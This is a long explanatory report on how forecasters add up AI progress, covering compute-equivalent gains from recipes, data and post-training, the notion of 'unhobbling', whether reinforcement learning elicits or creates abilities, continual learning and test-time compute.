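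The size of this distortion in a growth rate depends on how often someone measures the rate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But the company could also use the new methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the efficiency gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

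In this example, the growth in compute inflates the year's gain by a factor of 1.3, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. A comparison with LSTMs over a decade of rapid compute growth could inflate the gain far more. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each model with a recent one. If so, the rates they quote internally are only slightly higher than they would be if compute were fixed. Outsiders cannot check this because the companies do not publish the scaling curves. Public estimates that fit a single trend to many years of models are more prone to this inflation.

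### Better recipes and better data

A is itself a product of several gains, because developers improve both the model recipe (the network design, optimiser and training settings) and the training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested whether those two gains are independent. They chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because measuring loss on one kind of text would put models trained on other text at a disadvantage.

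At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better recipes were worth 3.7 times the compute, and six years of better data were worth 12 times. A formula that adds separate contributions from the recipe and the data explains 88% of the variance in scores. Patel and Han conclude that the gains are mostly independent, meaning that a new dataset helps an old recipe about as much as it helps a new one. Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of 44, or 1.6 orders of magnitude.

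This is useful support for adding gains, but explaining 88% of the variance leaves more room for interaction than it seems to. For example, in a grid of two recipes and two collections, either improvement alone might raise the score by 1 point, and both together by 1.5. An additive formula would still explain 95% of the variance, although summing the separate gains would give 2 points and overstate the combined gain by a third. Some of the unexplained 12% is also noise, and benchmark scores are noisier than losses. Adding points is equivalent to adding orders of magnitude only where each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same number of points.

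The grid shows that two improvements barely interfere with each other in small runs. Unlike the LSTM experiments, it doesn't test whether either improvement keeps its value as runs get larger. All seven recipes also came after the switch to transformers. Where the studies overlap, they roughly agree that changes to the transformer since its early days are worth only a small factor at small scale.

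A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 1/400 of GPT-2's training compute and 1/2,000,000 of GPT-4's. Patel and Han doubt that the split between recipes and data holds at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of low-quality text without much harm. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to read it dozens of times, which works less well than reading a larger, lower-quality set once. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. This is the reverse of the derivation above, since the large gain seen in small runs disappears with scale.

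The bias may run the other way for recipes. Much of the work on network design has gone into making huge runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. These changes bring almost no benefit in a small run, but the old recipe may fail in a very large one, and then the new recipe's gain can't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

The grid does not include post-training. It supports adding the two pretraining gains together, but it is not evidence that a third factor for unhobbling would combine with them as neatly.

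### Gains that do the same job twice

Post-training offers clearer cases of overlap. Suppose that prompting a model to reason step by step improves its performance as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose also that reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason gives the same gain, measured without the prompt. Adding the two orders of magnitude predicts a 100-fold gain. But both methods work by getting the model to write out its reasoning, and the trained model does that without the prompt. Prompting it as well adds little, so the combined gain might be only 12-fold, or 1.1 orders of magnitude instead of 2.

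Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found a similar pattern on the GSM8K word problems. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. It raised the score of Mathstral, a model of similar size that its developer had tuned for mathematical reasoning, only from 83.8% to 86.1%. Mathstral's higher starting score explains only part of the difference, since the phrase removed 43% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mathstral's. Worked examples, the older form of chain-of-thought prompting, lowered Mathstral's score. With examples from the benchmark's own training set, it scored 74.2% at best, nearly ten points below its score with neither the phrase nor examples. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating someone else's style and format distracts a model that already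 has a good method.

Llama and Mathstral differ in more than their reasoning training, so this doesn't measure overlap cleanly. A clean measurement would compare four versions of a single model: plain, prompted, trained, and both prompted and trained.

Even a baseline without chain of thought is now hard to obtain. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons of prompted and unprompted models, nothing prevented the unprompted model from reasoning anyway. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested gained 2.7 points from chain of thought compared with answers it had merely been asked to keep short, and 16.0 points compared with answers it was forced to give directly.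 Either figure could be reported as "the gain from chain of thought". A forecaster who adds the 16-point gain to a separate gain for reasoning training counts much of the same improvement twice.

Yearly rates can also overlap because of how researchers estimate them. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of efficiency growth leaves out post-training, so a forecaster can add a separate post-training factor without obvious double counting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a higher estimate, sixfold a year, based on the benchmark scores of finished models, and Epoch AI notes that this estimate includes some post-training gains. Multiplying it by Anthropic's threefold guess for post-training would give 18-fold a year, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, but would count an unknown share of the post-training gains twice.

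### Gains that depend on each other

Prompting and reasoning training are substitutes: having one makes the other less valuable. Two gains are complements if having one makes the other more valuable. With a and b for what each gain is worth alone, in orders of magnitude, the value of having both is

a + b + i

where i is the interaction between them. It is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. A simple sum sets i to zero, which means that a developer who stopped improving base models would still get the full benefit of every later advance in post-training.

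There is a good case that better base models and post-training are complements. No tuning or scaffolding would have made GPT-2 useful for operating a computer, because it was too weak to benefit. Epoch AI thinks tuning on human feedback and training on reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time with models like GPT-2, but that both probably matter a lot at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The gains from a larger base model may also depend on post-training. The larger model may be capable of longer and messier tasks that older post-training methods weren't designed to bring out. On short benchmarks that the previous generation had nearly mastered, it would score only slightly better, so pretraining would seem to have stopped helping until someone developed the tools and tuning for the harder tasks. A company might therefore shift effort from pretraining to post-training either because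 the two are substitutes and it needs to replace a method that no longer yields gains, or because they are complements and post-training is limiting the gains from pretraining. News of the shift fits both explanations equally well.

One reason to expect complements in reinforcement learning is that training has nothing to strengthen unless the model sometimes produces a correct answer. If a model solves a type of problem once in 100 tries, 64 attempts will include at least one success 47% of the time. If it solves one in 10,000, that chance falls to 0.6%, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. A better base model can therefore make a previously ineffective training method work.

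Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by pretraining models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic stories, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen, and then applying reinforcement learning. In one experiment they varied how much of the pretraining text used a particular story setting. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, it worked well even on problems with 20 steps, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

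More pretraining does not always make reinforcement learning more valuable, though. In another experiment, the models had already practised problems of 2 to 10 steps in pretraining. On those problems, reinforcement learning made the first answer correct more often, but it did not increase the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 128 tries. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what the models had practised, increased that share both for those problems and for harder ones. So the two kinds of training can be complements while the base model lacks basic skills and substitutes once pretraining has covered the task. No constant value of i fits both cases. The experiments used tiny models and artificial problems, so the thresholds would not carry over to commercial systems.

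Evidence from more realistic models supports the same conclusion. *PRISM* (2026) covers six model families and a stage called mid-training, in which developers continue next-token training on selected material such as mathematics, code and science before starting reinforcement learning. Together, mid-training and reinforcement learning raised the average over six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Mid-training contributed 14 to 18 points and reinforcement learning another 8 to 12. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base models did much less, and most of them still scored close to zero on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. This makes it hard to count pretraining and post-training gains separately, because mid-training uses the same method as pretraining but part of its value is that it makes post-training work.

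When design changes are complements, even the order in which they are measured affects the sum of their gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the value of individual changes by taking a modern transformer and putting back one old component at a time. Multiplying those values by the gain from replacing the LSTM predicts that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM in small runs. The measured figure is the 7.9 mentioned earlier, so the sum is too high by 0.4 orders of magnitude. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it ever did in a Model T. Each old component reduces efficiency more because the parts around it no longer suit it, and the product counts that extra loss again for every component. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain. For four of the changes, the separate values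 predict a combined gain of about 3.5 times, while the measured gain is 1.3 times from fitted curves or 2.7 times from individual training runs.

Adding improvements to the old design one at a time would have the opposite bias, because each would look weak without the others. Most published post-training gains are measured by adding one technique to an existing model. Their sum is therefore likely to be too high for techniques that do the same job and too low for techniques that need each other or a better base model, and the two errors would cancel only by chance.

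In forecasts that count post-training as a third factor, its yearly gain may also depend on progress in base models. MacAskill and Moorhouse's threefold annual rate comes from years in which base models were also improving quickly. If post-training needs better base models, that rate would fall when pretraining progress slowed, much as scale-dependent efficiency gains would fall when compute growth slowed.

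### One kind of performance

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. That additional training counts as zero orders of magnitude when measured by loss, but as a large gain when measured by what the models could do.

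A forecaster who uses studies of loss for compute and algorithmic efficiency, but benchmark scores for post-training, can add the gains only if base models with equal loss score equally well on the benchmark. If they do, a method that cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 10 also cuts the compute needed to reach a given score by the same factor. A tenfold post-training gain measured on that benchmark can then multiply that saving, provided the other conditions hold.

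The sum of the gains is valid only for the benchmark on which they were measured. A model with a hundredfold gain on science questions might have a gain of tenfold or less on translation. InstructGPT's tuning, for example, made translation slightly worse. Combining all abilities into a single number requires weighting them, and the number of orders of magnitude attributed to post-training then depends on the weights.

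The assumption is weaker for improvements in data, even within pretraining. Developers can choose text that resembles the tasks they care about, which may raise scores on those tasks far more than it improves prediction of text in general. Losses also cannot be compared between models that split text into tokens differently, because the split determines what each model has to predict. The MIT researchers therefore left data and tokenisation out of their experiments and borrowed factors of about 3 and 1.6 from other studies. They multiplied these by their own 7.9 and a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts to get a total gain of 76 in small runs. That product combines gains in loss with gains that loss cannot measure. It is good enough to show, as they intended, that small runs had improved by well under a factor of 100, but it would be a poor basis for a precise forecast.

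Benchmark scores are also biased, since developers may train models towards the tests. Epoch AI suspects that this makes efficiency appear to grow somewhat faster than it does for real work, but not by much, because models that improve on benchmarks usually improve elsewhere too.

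## Is unhobbling a single, measurable thing?

To add unhobbling to a count of orders of magnitude, a forecaster has to decide which improvements count as unhobbling. Situational Awareness distinguishes it from algorithmic efficiency, which produces a better base model from the same compute. Unhobbling is "paradigm-expanding" progress that gets more use out of a base model. The essay also lists what models still lacked in 2024, including long-term memory, control of a computer and knowledge of the user's company. Critics doubt that improvements in these areas can be measured in the same unit or will continue at a steady rate. They also object to the word "unhobbling" because it implies that the model already has the ability, and some think that overcoming certain deficits will require a new discovery.

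### One unit for unlike things

The fixes act on different parts of an AI system.

| Hobble | Usual fix | What the fix changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continues a question instead of answering it | Tuning on human feedback | The model's parameters |
| Answers with the first thing it generates | Step-by-step reasoning | The prompt or the parameters, and the compute per answer |
| Cannot look things up or run code | Tools | The information and actions available to the model |
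| Cannot take in a long document | Longer context | The network and its training |
| Gets lost in a long project | Scaffolding | The number of calls to the model and their order |
| Retains nothing between sessions | Saved notes, or further training | The surrounding software, or the parameters |

"Unlocking" only loosely describes some forms of unhobbling. A longer context window usually requires new training, and a browser supplies facts the model never learned.

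Some critics call the order of magnitude, as Aschenbrenner uses it, a made-up unit. They say he applies the term to compute, to better algorithms and sometimes to ability itself, so nobody can tell what the vertical axis of his chart measures. Defenders reply that the unit is always training compute, that he converts unhobbling into it using compute-equivalent gain, and that a gain can be real even if it is hard to measure.

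The defenders are right as a matter of definition, since converting to compute puts a prompt and a web browser on one scale, just as prices do for a haircut and a bag of rice. But the estimates of Davidson and colleagues showed that the compute equivalent of an improvement varies enormously between tasks. A single figure for unhobbling therefore needs a fixed set of tasks with fixed weights, much as a price index needs a fixed basket of goods. Aschenbrenner does not specify such a set, and an obvious candidate, the work of a remote employee, includes many tasks that have no compute equivalent.

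### Steps or a steady rate

In his essay's opening summary, Aschenbrenner lists unhobbling among the "trendlines" he traces. He gives yearly rates for compute and algorithmic efficiency, but for unhobbling he gives only a start and an end, "from chatbot to agent". He also suggests that algorithmic progress, including unhobbling, may account for most of the gains on the current trend.

Aschenbrenner's critics accept that step-by-step reasoning and scaffolding improve models, but see no reason to expect exponential improvement from them year after year. The change from not writing out reasoning to writing it out can happen only once. Aschenbrenner partly agrees. In explaining why progress should slow in the 2030s, he says algorithms probably won't reach a hard limit but unhobblings are "likely finite".

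One-time gains can still add up to a trend. The Chinchilla correction was one, and many such gains together produced the steady growth that Ho and colleagues measured. Aschenbrenner likewise argues that individual efficiency discoveries look random but form a straight line over the long run. Unhobbling could behave the same way if researchers kept finding new hobbles as fast as they removed old ones.

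There is much less evidence that unhobbling gains will continue at a steady rate than that algorithmic efficiency gains will. The efficiency trend for language models rests on eleven years of published results, whereas the threefold annual rate for post-training is an informal guess. Unhobbling also has a ceiling by definition, since a model that already makes full use of its abilities has nothing left to unlock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obstacles reduce the performance of today's models by 3 orders of magnitude and that fixes recover half an order a year. The gains would run out after six years, so a forecast that extended the rate to ten years would overstate them by 2 orders of magnitude.

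Stronger base models might raise the limit on what unhobbling can add, but its rate would then depend on progress in those models. This objection applies mainly to forecasts that give post-training its own yearly factor. Aschenbrenner forecasts a single change from chatbot to agent, which doesn't require a rate but does have to happen on time.

### Whether the ability was there already

The word "unhobbling" implies that a model already has an ability that something is keeping it from using. Aschenbrenner says this about GPT-4, writing that the "raw intelligence is (mostly) there". Critics say this lets him explain away any counterexample, because he can treat GPT-4's exam passes as evidence that it is as able as a smart high-schooler and attribute its failures at things a high-schooler could do to hobbling. On that reading, the school ages in his chart describe hypothetical, unhobbled versions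 of the models.

The idea is still current. In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue that AI models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. In a follow-up on the new benchmark LongCoT, *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab ask whether a poor score shows that a model can't do a task or only that people are using it badly.

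Tests can sometimes show whether unhobbling reveals an ability the model already had. If a model fails at a task but succeeds when someone adds a short prompt or a simple program that doesn't contain the solution, it already had most of what it needed. If every simple fix fails, hidden ability becomes less plausible. Some cases remain unclear, such as a model that performs a step correctly when told to but doesn't recognise when the step is needed. Even step-by-step reasoning does more than reveal existing ability, because writing out intermediate results lets a transformer carry out computations that it cannot do in a single pass.

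Aschenbrenner isn't consistent about this. In the main text he says a model has most of the raw capabilities for long projects and needs only "a few extra skills on top". In a footnote he says that unlocking long projects "will require a new kind of training", because the internet contains few records of someone's reasoning over a month of work. Researchers now study whether this kind of training reveals abilities a model already has or creates new ones, mostly in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

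### What a base model can do in many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

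pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that scores high on a single attempt is reliable, but one that needs hundreds of attempts to score high may produce correct solutions only rarely.

Models can rank differently when scored on one attempt per problem than when scored on whether any of 128 attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 2%. With 128 attempts, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 92%.

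Yue and colleagues found this reversal on all their mathematics benchmarks, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Results for programming and problems with images were similar. In one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

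They also looked for solutions that only the trained model could produce. On AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. For two AIME problems, a very small sample, they calculated how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that the base model already tended to produce answers of that kind. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 (distillation) beat its own base model at every number of attempts, so it had gained something that the base model lacked.

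These results support calling this kind of training "unhobbling", and they suggest a way to measure how hobbled a model is. Yue and colleagues subtracted the trained model's first-attempt score from the base model's score over 256 attempts. On one test set, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for six training algorithms. By this measure, better training could still bring out a great deal of ability.

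### Lucky answers

The measure can count lucky guesses as successes. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models benefit from such luck. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and used another AI model to judge the reasoning. On this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

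Yue and colleagues had anticipated that base models might guess some answers correctly, so they read some of the reasoning themselves. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. After excluding one ambiguous case, they found the same for 5 of 6 of the hardest AIME problems. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a guessed program almost never passes all its tests. Luck probably explains part of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

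Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more common. Suppose a tenth of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning gives it 20% of the time. If a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0, the average reward is 0.27. Correct reasoning averages 0.63 more than that and faulty reasoning 0.07 less, so training reinforces correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The proof assumes that some attempts already use correct reasoning, so it explains how a rare ability becomes reliable but doesn't show how a model could gain an ability it lacks entirely.

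Making a rare ability reliable can still look like creating one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, analyse training that maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another are

new odds = old odds × e^((R₁ − R₂) / β)

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the two answers and β is the strength of the penalty. Take a right answer with reward 1, a wrong one with reward 0, and β = 0.1. Training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so an answer that the base model gave once in a thousand attempts now comes up 96% of the time. A benchmark would show a jump from failure to mastery. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero.

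Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu define ability as what a model can produce in a realistic number of attempts. Training counts as elicitation if it changes the probabilities of outputs already within reach, and as creation if it brings new outputs within reach. This makes the distinction usable, but it depends on how many attempts are allowed. With enough attempts, some of what looked like creation counts as elicitation.

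### Success where every attempt had failed

A training run that starts from no successes is a harder test of the "already there" view. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) set up such a run using Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by patterns on coloured tape. They rewrote the game in their own programming notation and made up new puzzles, so that the puzzles could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. If the puzzles were equally hard, these 12,800 failures mean that the model's chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 4,000.

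Ordinary reinforcement learning did nothing, because a model that never succeeds earns no reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This raised the share of fully correct programs above zero, but it stayed below 1%. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

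By any practical standard, this model gained an ability it did not have before. Training gave it information about which partial solutions were promising, and the model built on that information. On a second task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of familiar skills, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, with accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

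The evidence on whether models can combine skills they have learned is mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of operations they had not seen. In *OMEGA*, by contrast, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that knew the individual skills and had never seen them combined did not improve.

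Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results only seem to conflict, because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Three small models received different amounts of preparation, then identical reinforcement learning on problems combining both operations. The table gives the results for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B.

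| Preparation | Success per attempt, before and after | Solved within 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the second row, the model performed each operation perfectly in isolation but learned nothing from training, because it never produced a complete solution to reward. A hundred examples were enough to change that. In the third row, training greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. In the last row, most of the gain was in reliability, as in the results of Yue and colleagues.

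Another of the models, Gemma-3-1B, had also solved none of the test problems before training, but it did improve without any combined examples. Qu searched its training records and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. A model that scores zero on a test can therefore still have a small ability that training can build on.

Researchers have also studied the models' internal workings, with inconclusive results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed which answers models gave without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that training appeared to create. Those it describes respond to phrases such as "we can write" or to the template for a final answer. They look more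 like habits of setting out a solution than new mathematical ability, although such habits may well help a model reach the right answer.

All of these experiments used small models, and most used artificial problems or short training runs, so they don't show how much of a leading company's progress comes from creating new abilities. They do show that the ability was already in the model in some cases but not in others, and that an experiment can distinguish the two. The distinction matters for forecasts because gains from elicitation have a ceiling, which a base model's score over many attempts roughly indicates. Gains from creation may exceed that ceiling, but they come from further training, and calling them unhobbling hides the resources that training requires.

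### Learning on the job

Some of what models lack may require a method that nobody has yet. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this argument in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He thought large companies were failing to transform their work with AI because the models lacked some fundamental capabilities needed for ordinary human labour, not because managers were too set in their ways. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast. The models often did a task well at the first try, but he could not give them general feedback and have them improve over months, as a human employee would. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning.

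Aschenbrenner had described almost the same deficit a year earlier as the "onboarding problem". He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents. Unlike Patel, he thought a very long context might be enough to fix this, since a model could read everything a new employee would gradually absorb. But he also noted that people turn what they read into lasting skill through practice, and that models had no equivalent way to move what they learn in context into their parameters. Patel's objection is essentially that this missing ability is the important problem, and that it may take years of research to solve.

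Critics of the child comparison argue that a preschooler is remarkable for the capacity to learn, which lets the child eventually become a researcher. They object that a chart comparing what GPT-2 and a preschooler can do at one moment leaves that capacity out.

Several replies hold that the deficit is smaller than it looks. A company can train a copy of a model further on its own field, such as law, which gives the model some experience of that field. Models have also been getting better at telling which actions led to success and at learning from few examples, abilities that partly explain how people learn from experience. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical than Patel about many of these points, and says that once he has worked out how to get AI to do something, that work is done for good. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*,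 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence against Patel's view.

Patel (2025) sharpens the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observes that AI companies were paying for simulated workplaces in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He adds that people don't have to rehearse using every piece of software they might need.

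This is a good argument against expecting a general remote worker soon, but it omits a third option. Models could become good enough at AI research through deliberate practice alone, and then help to solve continual learning. Aschenbrenner's AGI only has to do AI research, so his argument depends on whether models can learn that job in advance. This is more plausible for programming than for work that relies on one company's unwritten habits.

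There are two proposed routes to continual learning: giving a model saved notes and a long context, or updating its parameters. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that the first can replace the second for most practical purposes. It says that updating a model while it is in use usually either causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills, or allows only very small updates. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more optimistic about updating parameters. It compares current models to people with amnesia, since they keep their old knowledge but lose everything new when the conversation ends. It also cites research suggesting that learning in the parameters may be closer than most people assume, if the techniques work at larger scale.

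Patel expects partial progress rather than a single breakthrough. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. That last prediction can't be tested until the 2030s. The speed of learning will matter as much as the ability to learn. A model that updates its parameters after every correction, but needs a thousand corrections where a person needs one, would still be a poor new employee.

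Memory also shows why unhobbling is a hard category to use in forecasts. If saved notes are enough, the lack of memory was a hobble in Aschenbrenner's sense, and engineers could remove it within a year or two, but if models need a new training method to remember, the date depends on a discovery. Both problems are called a lack of memory, and Aschenbrenner gives no rule for telling them apart in advance.

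### Naming the hobble in advance

If forecasters named the hobble, the fix and the size of the gain they expect before anyone tried the fix, critics could no longer fairly accuse them of using unhobbling to explain away every failure.

Aschenbrenner comes close to this once, when he discusses how long a model can reason. He says GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes' thought, and suggests that perhaps a small amount of reinforcement learning could teach a model to plan and correct its errors. He estimates the gain from a result in the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace 1 order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, a model that could use millions of tokens, 4 orders of magnitude more, might match one with about 3 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute.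 Hex is a weak basis for this number, but the prediction is specific enough to test.

Qu proposes measurements that a forecaster could make on the base model first. One is the share of problems it solves within a realistic number of attempts. Another is how reliably it performs each step when told exactly what to do. A third is how much more often it finishes when given the opening steps of a correct solution. If the model does well on the individual steps and finishes easily with help, but rarely succeeds alone, the obstacle is probably combining the steps. If it fails at the steps themselves, it needs to learn them, so it would be wrong to call it hobbled.

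These measurements cannot yet support a forecast. Qu has not shown that testing the steps separately improves on counting successful attempts, and some of the models failed the test for an operation they used correctly in longer solutions. Real work is also much harder to divide into steps than operations on five digits are.

A usable prediction about memory might be that, by a given date, a store of saved notes will raise an unchanged base model's success on tasks from the fourth week of a simulated office job from 30% to 60%. The forecaster would have to cap additional training at, say, 0.1% of pretraining compute and rule out learning from a stronger model's solutions, since distillation brings in ability from outside. If success stayed at 30%, the forecaster would have to give up the claim that missing notes were what held the model back. If it reached 60%, testing larger base models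 without notes on the same tasks would show how much extra compute was needed to match the gain, or that no amount was enough.

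## Are reasoning models a case of unhobbling or of more compute?

Reasoning models began as unhobbling and have increasingly become a way to use more compute. The first ones gained a lot from a little extra training, much as Aschenbrenner had guessed. Developers then got further gains from far larger reinforcement-learning runs and longer answers. Forecasters have to decide where each of these belongs in a count of orders of magnitude, and the choice can change one model's total by a factor of 100.

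### The test-time compute overhang

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the arithmetic a model does when someone uses it. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that models have a large "test-time compute overhang", meaning that they could do much more if able to think for longer. He treats each token as a word of inner monologue and converts tokens into working time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

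| Tokens of reasoning | Human equivalent | Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 0 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 |
| Millions | Several months | 4 |

His estimate that the overhang is worth about 3 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute comes from Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 Hex-playing networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, so a bigger tree means more inference compute. Jones found that a network with 10 times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the inference compute. The base-10 logarithm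 of 15 is about 1.2, so

orders of training compute replaced = extra orders of inference compute / 1.2

The table's four extra orders would therefore replace 3.3 orders of training compute. Aschenbrenner rounds this down to 3 and compares it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He left unhobbling out of his total, so these 3 orders would be added to his best guess of 5.

The conversion goes beyond Jones's data, in which the tree ranged from 1 to 512 positions, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. Each network's strength also levelled off as its tree grew. A Hex program can always determine which moves are legal and who has won, whereas a model reasoning about a business plan has no such check on its steps.

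Token counts have since far exceeded those in the last row of the table. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), AI agents used 1.41 billion tokens, not counting text they reread from a cache, at a list price of about $3,300. At 100 tokens a minute, that is 113 years of full-time work. But the total includes text the agents read as well as text they wrote, and several agents shared the work under human direction, so it doesn't show that one model can follow a single line of thought for that long.

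### What a little reinforcement learning did

In September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner suggested that a little reinforcement learning might unlock longer reasoning, OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning taught the model to break problems into simpler steps, notice mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

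OpenAI did not disclose how much compute the training took. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of them, R1-Zero, is an unusually clean case because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions.

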